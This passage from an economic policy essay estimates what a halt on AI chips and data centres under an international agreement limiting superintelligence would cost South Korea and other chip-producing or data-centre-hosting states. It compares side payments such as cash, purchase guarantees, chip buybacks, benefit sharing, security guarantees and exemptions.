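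If 80 per cent of the AI chips are for new data centres and the rest replace existing chips, the halt would immediately cost South Korea $363 billion in orders. It would also end the memory shortage. If this halved the price of the remaining $393 billion of chips, South Korea would lose another $196 billion, for a total of $559 billion.

| Yearly loss | Sales only to members | Halt to new data centres |
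|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | $23 billion | $559 billion |
| Share of all chip exports | 3% | 74% |
| Tax revenue | $3.6 billion (4.9 trillion won) | $89 billion (121 trillion won) |
| Share of expected tax revenue in 2027 | 0.8% | 20% |

The halt would cost almost 25 times as much as the members-only rule. Different assumptions would narrow the gap but not close it. If nobody else wanted China's chips, the members-only rule would cost $113 billion. If the halt reduced other chip prices by only a quarter, it would cost $461 billion.

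These figures probably understate China's importance, because chips may make up a larger share of South Korea's exports to China than of its exports to other countries. But American rules already keep some high-bandwidth memory out of China, so an agreement could not take those sales away.

A loss of $559 billion would leave South Korea exporting $196 billion of chips a year, close to the annual rate of about $207 billion in November 2025. The halt would therefore roughly undo twelve months of growth. Donors could argue that a state has no claim to profits it had never made before 2026. South Korea could answer that, because of those profits, its companies have since committed money to new factories and its government to new spending.

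The lost exports would equal nearly a fifth of South Korea's national output before subtracting imported materials, compared with the World Bank's figure of 30 per cent for Jordan in the Gulf crisis. South Korea can absorb a shock far better than Jordan could, with a trade surplus of $344 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, but the halt would still cost it more than a year's surplus.

South Korea could also partly insure itself. Swings in tax revenue have revived calls for a Future Fund that would save some of the money from good years (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*). Jun puts the fund's potential resources at 212 trillion won, enough to replace the tax lost under a halt for about 21 months. The government would have to save the money before the agreement took effect, but it is preparing its largest budget ever.

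## Whether an AI agreement would need to compensate them

The most detailed draft agreement to limit AI offers no money to governments that would lose revenue. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead the agreement and their influence to bring in nearly all other states, some reluctantly. They may be right about chip-producing states, which could lose enormous sums but would earn little by breaking an agreement their main customers had joined. Data-centre hosts would lose far less and could do more damage on their own, so the case for paying them is stronger.

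### What the proposals offer

The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, described as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting states with "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and using economic sanctions if that isn't enough. Members could keep making and running AI chips under inspection. They would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members, and could use sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against anyone trying to build superintelligence. In the commentary on the draft, being free to make chips without facing sabotage or military force is listed as an incentive to join.

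The draft treats chipmakers much better than the companies that supply their machines. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead, although the agreement's Executive Council could cap total production at a level that replaced ageing chips and allowed modest growth. Every sale of machines for making AI chips, even between members, would need the Council's unanimous consent. The draft also restricts research on better AI chips and better ways of making them. Chipmakers buy new machines partly to make better chips, so machine makers in the Netherlands and Japan could lose sales even without a production cap.

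The draft would not compensate South Korea's government, but it does discuss payments to others. Governments could buy chips from their owners, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved chips into monitored sites. If the US government seized chips, the Constitution would require it to pay for them. As an example of using incentives alongside penalties, the draft cites a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, so unemployed researchers might also receive something.

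Chip-producing states would also have little say. At first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, which could amend the agreement without the other members' consent. The Council could invite selected states to join its debates, which would give them about as much power as Article 50 gives a state that consults the Security Council. It could also give other states a seat, which would be valuable to South Korea or the Netherlands because it carries a veto. Granting a seat would cost the leading states no money, but the new Council member could use its veto to demand further concessions, as Hungary and Slovakia have done in the EU.

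Taiwan is harder to accommodate. Scher and colleagues propose that it accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. As a non-member, it could hardly hold a seat on the Council and would have no claim on a compensation fund reserved for members.

Other proposals rely on access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI, which would give countries a key incentive to take part. The agency would also promote benefit sharing, which means giving states access to AI systems, computing power or the income from them. This arrangement could work well for the UAE or Malaysia, which need imported chips for their data centres.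 It is less attractive to a country that produces chips, because its main problem is losing customers.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of government safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The paper also reviews incentives, including joint research, benefit sharing and limits on trade with uncertified states.

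This kind of treaty would cost chip producers little until somebody ordered a pause. If a pause cut South Korea's AI chip sales by 10 per cent, the country would lose about $45 billion a year at November 2026 sales rates. With a one-in-five chance of a pause each year, the expected loss would be $9 billion. A guarantee that paid out only during a pause would fit this risk better than a fixed yearly payment. Belgium wanted a similar guarantee before it would let the EU use Russia's frozen assets.

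*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) includes money for governments among several options, but it focuses mainly on countries where national income per head was $14,005 or less in 2023. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and the Gulf hosts are all above that line, while Malaysia was below it. The sums pledged so far are also tiny compared with chip revenue. An American partnership to widen access to AI pledged $100 million, less than half a per cent of what South Korea could lose each year under an agreement that only stopped sales to non-members.

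Two older proposals would raise money for other purposes. Under *The Windfall Clause* (2019), AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. An agreement that limited AI would make that threshold harder to reach, so there might be no money when chip producers asked for it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would pool its members' funds to obtain AI systems and distribute them to underserved groups. A country as rich as South Korea would probably pay into it.

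### Why unpaid states might stop enforcing

Everyone would benefit from a safer world, but a few industries would bear much of the cost. Samsung and SK Hynix would know exactly which orders they had lost, and the South Korean government could see the effect in its tax receipts, but voters would find it much harder to see a disaster that had not happened. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they do not propose how to divide those costs between countries.

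The chip industry is also unusually concentrated. Belfield notes that each item on the main international control list for dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Scher and colleagues say that most AI chips probably come from two or three factories. A government that let chips leave such a factory unrecorded could do a great deal of damage.

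Such a government would have good reason to stay in the agreement while enforcing it badly. Under the draft, a state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, then surrender or disable its large AI computing clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. For Taiwan or South Korea, this would mean giving up its most valuable industry. Either would lose much less by remaining a member and employing too few inspectors. Jordan, for example, officially observed the Iraq embargo while continuing to buy Iraqi oil. The penalty for leaving could also make a chip producer reluctant to join, because joining would put its factories at risk if it later fell out with the United States or China.

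Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a type of Nvidia AI processor, into China despite existing controls. Better-paid customs officers might have stopped some of these chips. But private traders do much of the smuggling, and compensation paid to a finance ministry gives them no reason to stop.

### Which states could break the agreement alone

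Iraq could export oil as soon as one neighbour opened its border. Making advanced AI chips requires several countries' cooperation, because most of these chips combine Taiwanese processors with South Korean memory, and chipmakers need Dutch machines. If South Korea broke the agreement while the others enforced it, its factories could run for a while and Samsung could make some processors itself, but the country would have trouble getting new machines, spare parts and foreign processors.

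If any one of three suppliers could stop most new production of AI chips, compensation should cost less in total, because donors would need only one of them to enforce reliably and could choose the one that asked for least. The Netherlands, for example, has much less to lose than South Korea. Stopping Dutch exports would take effect slowly, however, because chipmakers already own many of ASML's machines. China also has a domestic supply chain that produces some of these chips.

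Existing chips are easier to misuse, because anyone who has enough of them in one place can train a model without help from another country. Scher and colleagues calculate how long it would take to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations:

| Number of H100s or equivalent | Days to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 12 |
| 100 | 117 |
| 16 | 731 |

G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia are each allowed to buy 35,000 Nvidia chips, enough for either company to pass the limit in less than a day if nobody was watching. One uncooperative host could therefore defeat the agreement, which makes states that host data centres more like Iraq's neighbours than chip-producing states are.

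Hosts should also be cheaper to compensate. On the assumptions used earlier, the planned campus in Abu Dhabi would spend about $2.6 billion a year on electricity at full power. The UAE would probably want more, but even several times that amount would be small compared with South Korea's possible losses.

### How much a chip producer could demand

A worldwide halt to new data centres could cost South Korea $559 billion a year in exports. That is about 35 times the total that donors pledged during the Gulf crisis, and no government is likely to pay it. But the participation condition compares what a state earns by enforcing with what it could earn by refusing. If the United States and China both stopped building data centres, South Korea could not recover most of those sales by breaking the agreement.

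If countries outside the agreement bought a tenth of the AI chips that South Korea sold before the halt, breaking the agreement to supply them would bring in about $45 billion a year, or $36 billion in profit at 80 cents per dollar of exports. After a halt, South Korea would still export about $196 billion of chips a year. If supplying non-members carried a one-in-four chance of losing those exports, the expected loss would be about $39 billion in profit. South Korea would do slightly better by enforcing the agreement, even if nobody paid it and it cared nothing about safety.

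If China stayed outside the agreement and kept building data centres, South Korea could resume selling to a large customer. China may be buying about $113 billion of South Korean AI chips a year, worth $90 billion in profit. The expected penalty would still be $39 billion, so donors would have to pay South Korea about $51 billion a year to cover the difference. If South Korea expected to receive only 53 cents of each promised dollar, donors would have to promise $97 billion. The size of the payment therefore depends more on whether China joins than on how much South Korea has lost.

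These sums leave out the safety benefit to South Korea itself. The halt would cost the country about $447 billion a year in profit. If its government valued each of its 52 million people's lives at $3 million, the total would be $156 trillion. South Korea would then break even if its enforcement lowered the yearly chance of everyone there dying by about 0.3 percentage points. A reduction of only 0.01 points would be worth about $16 billion a year.

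The case for compensation depends heavily on how dangerous governments think AI is. Scher and colleagues expect states to join once they understand the risks, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should motivate a halt. But they acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to one. A state that accepts the danger may still doubt that its own enforcement makes much difference, though this doubt is less convincing from a state with one of the few essential factories than from one with a small data centre.

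South Korea could also keep selling memory for phones, ordinary computers and permitted AI services. Its sales of memory for AI would depend on any production cap. If a year's sales equal half of all the AI chips in use, and each chip lasts five years, a cap that allowed only replacements would eventually cut sales by 60 per cent. The drop would be larger at first, because most chips in use would still be fairly new.

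Another objection is that these countries are rich. Taxpayers elsewhere would resist compensating South Korea for the end of a boom that had made its companies some of the most profitable in the world. Unlike Saudi Arabia in 1990, the likely donors would also be losing money, because a halt would hurt Nvidia as well as its Korean suppliers.

South Korea's wealth is a good reason not to give it charity, but it doesn't guarantee that South Korea will cooperate. Belgium is also rich, and it refused to risk its own money for a plan that most other EU members wanted. If South Korea's cooperation were essential, and the United States and China could not threaten it convincingly, they might have to pay it whether or not it deserved the money.

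Payments could also encourage states to build the capacity that the agreement was meant to limit. If donors paid $3 billion a year for every large memory factory that stood idle, a $20 billion factory would pay for itself in less than seven years without making any chips. Companies would have a reason to start building as soon as negotiations began. Idle factories would also make it easier for a state to leave the agreement and quickly resume production, the danger that the draft's production cap is supposed to reduce.

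Donors could avoid this by compensating only for income a state was already earning before talks began. The amount owed would then depend heavily on the date chosen. With a baseline of November 2025, for example, South Korea's loss from the halt would be measured at about $11 billion a year instead of $559 billion. A compromise might cover factories already under construction when talks began but exclude later ones.

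### Comparing the ways to pay

Donors could use at least six kinds of side payment. The table compares who would bear the cost of each, what would make its delivery more reliable, and whether the payment would add to the AI capability the agreement is meant to limit.

| Side payment | Who bears the cost | What would make delivery more reliable | Effect on AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Taxpayers in leading states, or AI companies through a tax | Money deposited in advance and released in instalments | None directly, though a state could spend it on chips |
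| Purchase guarantees | Governments that promise to buy | Contracts with fixed prices and volumes | Small for ordinary chips, large for AI memory |
| Buying up chips | The host government or a shared fund | Payment when the owner hands over the chips | Falls if the buyer destroys them |
| Benefit sharing | AI companies and their governments | Several independent suppliers | Small for supervised services, large for chips |
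| Security guarantees | The guarantor's taxpayers and armed forces | A treaty and troops already in place | None, unless they include military AI |
| Exemptions | Everyone, through a higher risk | Written permission for a fixed period | Rises directly |

#### Cash

Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may prefer cash to goods or services of the same value because they can spend it on anything. But recipients also have good reason to doubt that the cash will arrive. The UN asks rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, and only five of the 31 OECD countries that Dennis and colleagues counted exceeded this in 2023.

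Under the draft agreement, Executive Council members fund the regular budget through assessed contributions. The United States and China could add compensation to that budget, which would be more dependable than asking for donations each year. But the Council has to agree on the budget, so either government could block the payments. Depositing two or three years of compensation in advance would protect recipients from sudden cuts, and donors could still withhold later instalments from a state that stopped enforcing.

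Dennis and colleagues also discuss a public fund that would own shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund makes sense as insurance against AI making the world more unequal, because it would grow as the companies did. It would work badly as compensation for a limit on AI, because a halt that cost South Korea its chip revenue would also reduce the dividends meant to replace that revenue.

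#### Purchase guarantees and buying up chips

Governments sometimes promise to buy a product before companies have developed it. Dennis and colleagues suggest using such promises to encourage AI applications for poorer countries, but similar promises could also protect chip producers if prices collapsed. In the earlier estimate, a halt to new data centres halves the price of chips that had been earning South Korea $393 billion a year. If donors guaranteed three-quarters of the old price, they would have to pay the difference, about $98 billion a year.

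A government guarantee to buy memory chips would help the companies directly and keep their factories open. But the companies would have little reason to produce less, and governments would have to store the surplus or find a use for it. A stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, for example, could help a state resume banned AI training. A guarantee should therefore cover only memory for phones and ordinary computers, up to a fixed volume.

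Buying up existing chips would reduce capability instead. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price a million would cost about $31 billion, although older chips should be cheaper. They rate compensation as very useful for gathering up clusters of 16 to 100 chips within a country, but give it no role for clusters of 10,000 or more, which governments can find easily.

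The money from a buyback would go to whoever owned the chips. In Malaysia that would often be an American company, while local workers and electricity suppliers would get nothing. Owners might spend the money on newer chips, so a buyback would work only if the agreement already controlled new sales. Under the draft, even broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

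#### Benefit sharing

Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI conditional on joining an agreement, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme. Access is worth little as compensation if the recipient can buy the same thing anyway. South Korean companies can already pay for leading AI services, so a discount would not make up for tens of billions of dollars in lost exports. Malaysia and the Gulf states have more use for imported chips, but chips are also the form of access that would most increase what a host country could do if it broke the agreement.

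Supervised online access is safer because the supplier can limit what users do and cut them off. That control also makes the offer less attractive, because a country that runs its hospitals or tax office on a foreign AI system would be vulnerable if the supplier's government later wanted a concession on another issue. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a leading state could impose new trade controls and then offer to ease them as a reward. The recipient would then be giving something up for access it might have had without any agreement.

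Scher and colleagues mention chips with hardware locks that would stop working unless several parties regularly renewed their approval. Donors could then disable the chips of a host that hid its activities. But any party whose approval was required could also disable them during an unrelated dispute. A host might accept the locks more readily if an independent technical body had to find a breach first.

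Hosting shared facilities could be another form of compensation. Several proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would allow the most powerful AI training only in a joint international laboratory. Scher and colleagues also raise the possibility of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where other members could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The host would earn money from the site only while the agreement lasted, so it would have a reason to keep the agreement going. The other members would need to be sure that the host could not take over the computers, which would be among the most powerful in the world.

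#### Security guarantees

Security could be worth more to Taiwan than money. Other countries have a strong interest in Taiwan's safety because they depend on its chips, and a limit on AI could weaken that interest. The United States could offer firmer military protection in return for Taiwan's cooperation. But China claims Taiwan and would have to approve the arrangement as a member of the Executive Council, so a guarantee that satisfied Taiwan could keep China out of the agreement.

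A promise by China not to use force would avoid that problem, but nobody could make China keep it. South Korea and Japan already have defence treaties with the United States, so they would want something more. The United States could instead threaten to withdraw its protection, but doing so would weaken its own position in Asia.

#### Exemptions

Exemptions would cost donors as little under an AI agreement as they did under the Iraq sanctions, but they are the side payment most likely to undermine the agreement. Jordan's oil purchases gave Iraq a limited income each year, and the rest of the embargo still restricted what Iraq could buy. An exemption that left a host with 10,000 unsupervised H100s could allow a banned training run to finish in little more than a day.

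Exemptions for running existing AI models would be safer. With the methods used in 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could hinder training by requiring slower network cables. The draft also allows special permission for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, which can sometimes include training above the usual limit if inspectors supervise it. The UAE could be allowed to finish part of its campus on these terms and earn money by serving users.

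Such permission should expire unless the Executive Council renews it, because faster algorithms could make a safe number of chips dangerous within a few years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, three years from now 1,000 chips could do what takes 27,000 today.
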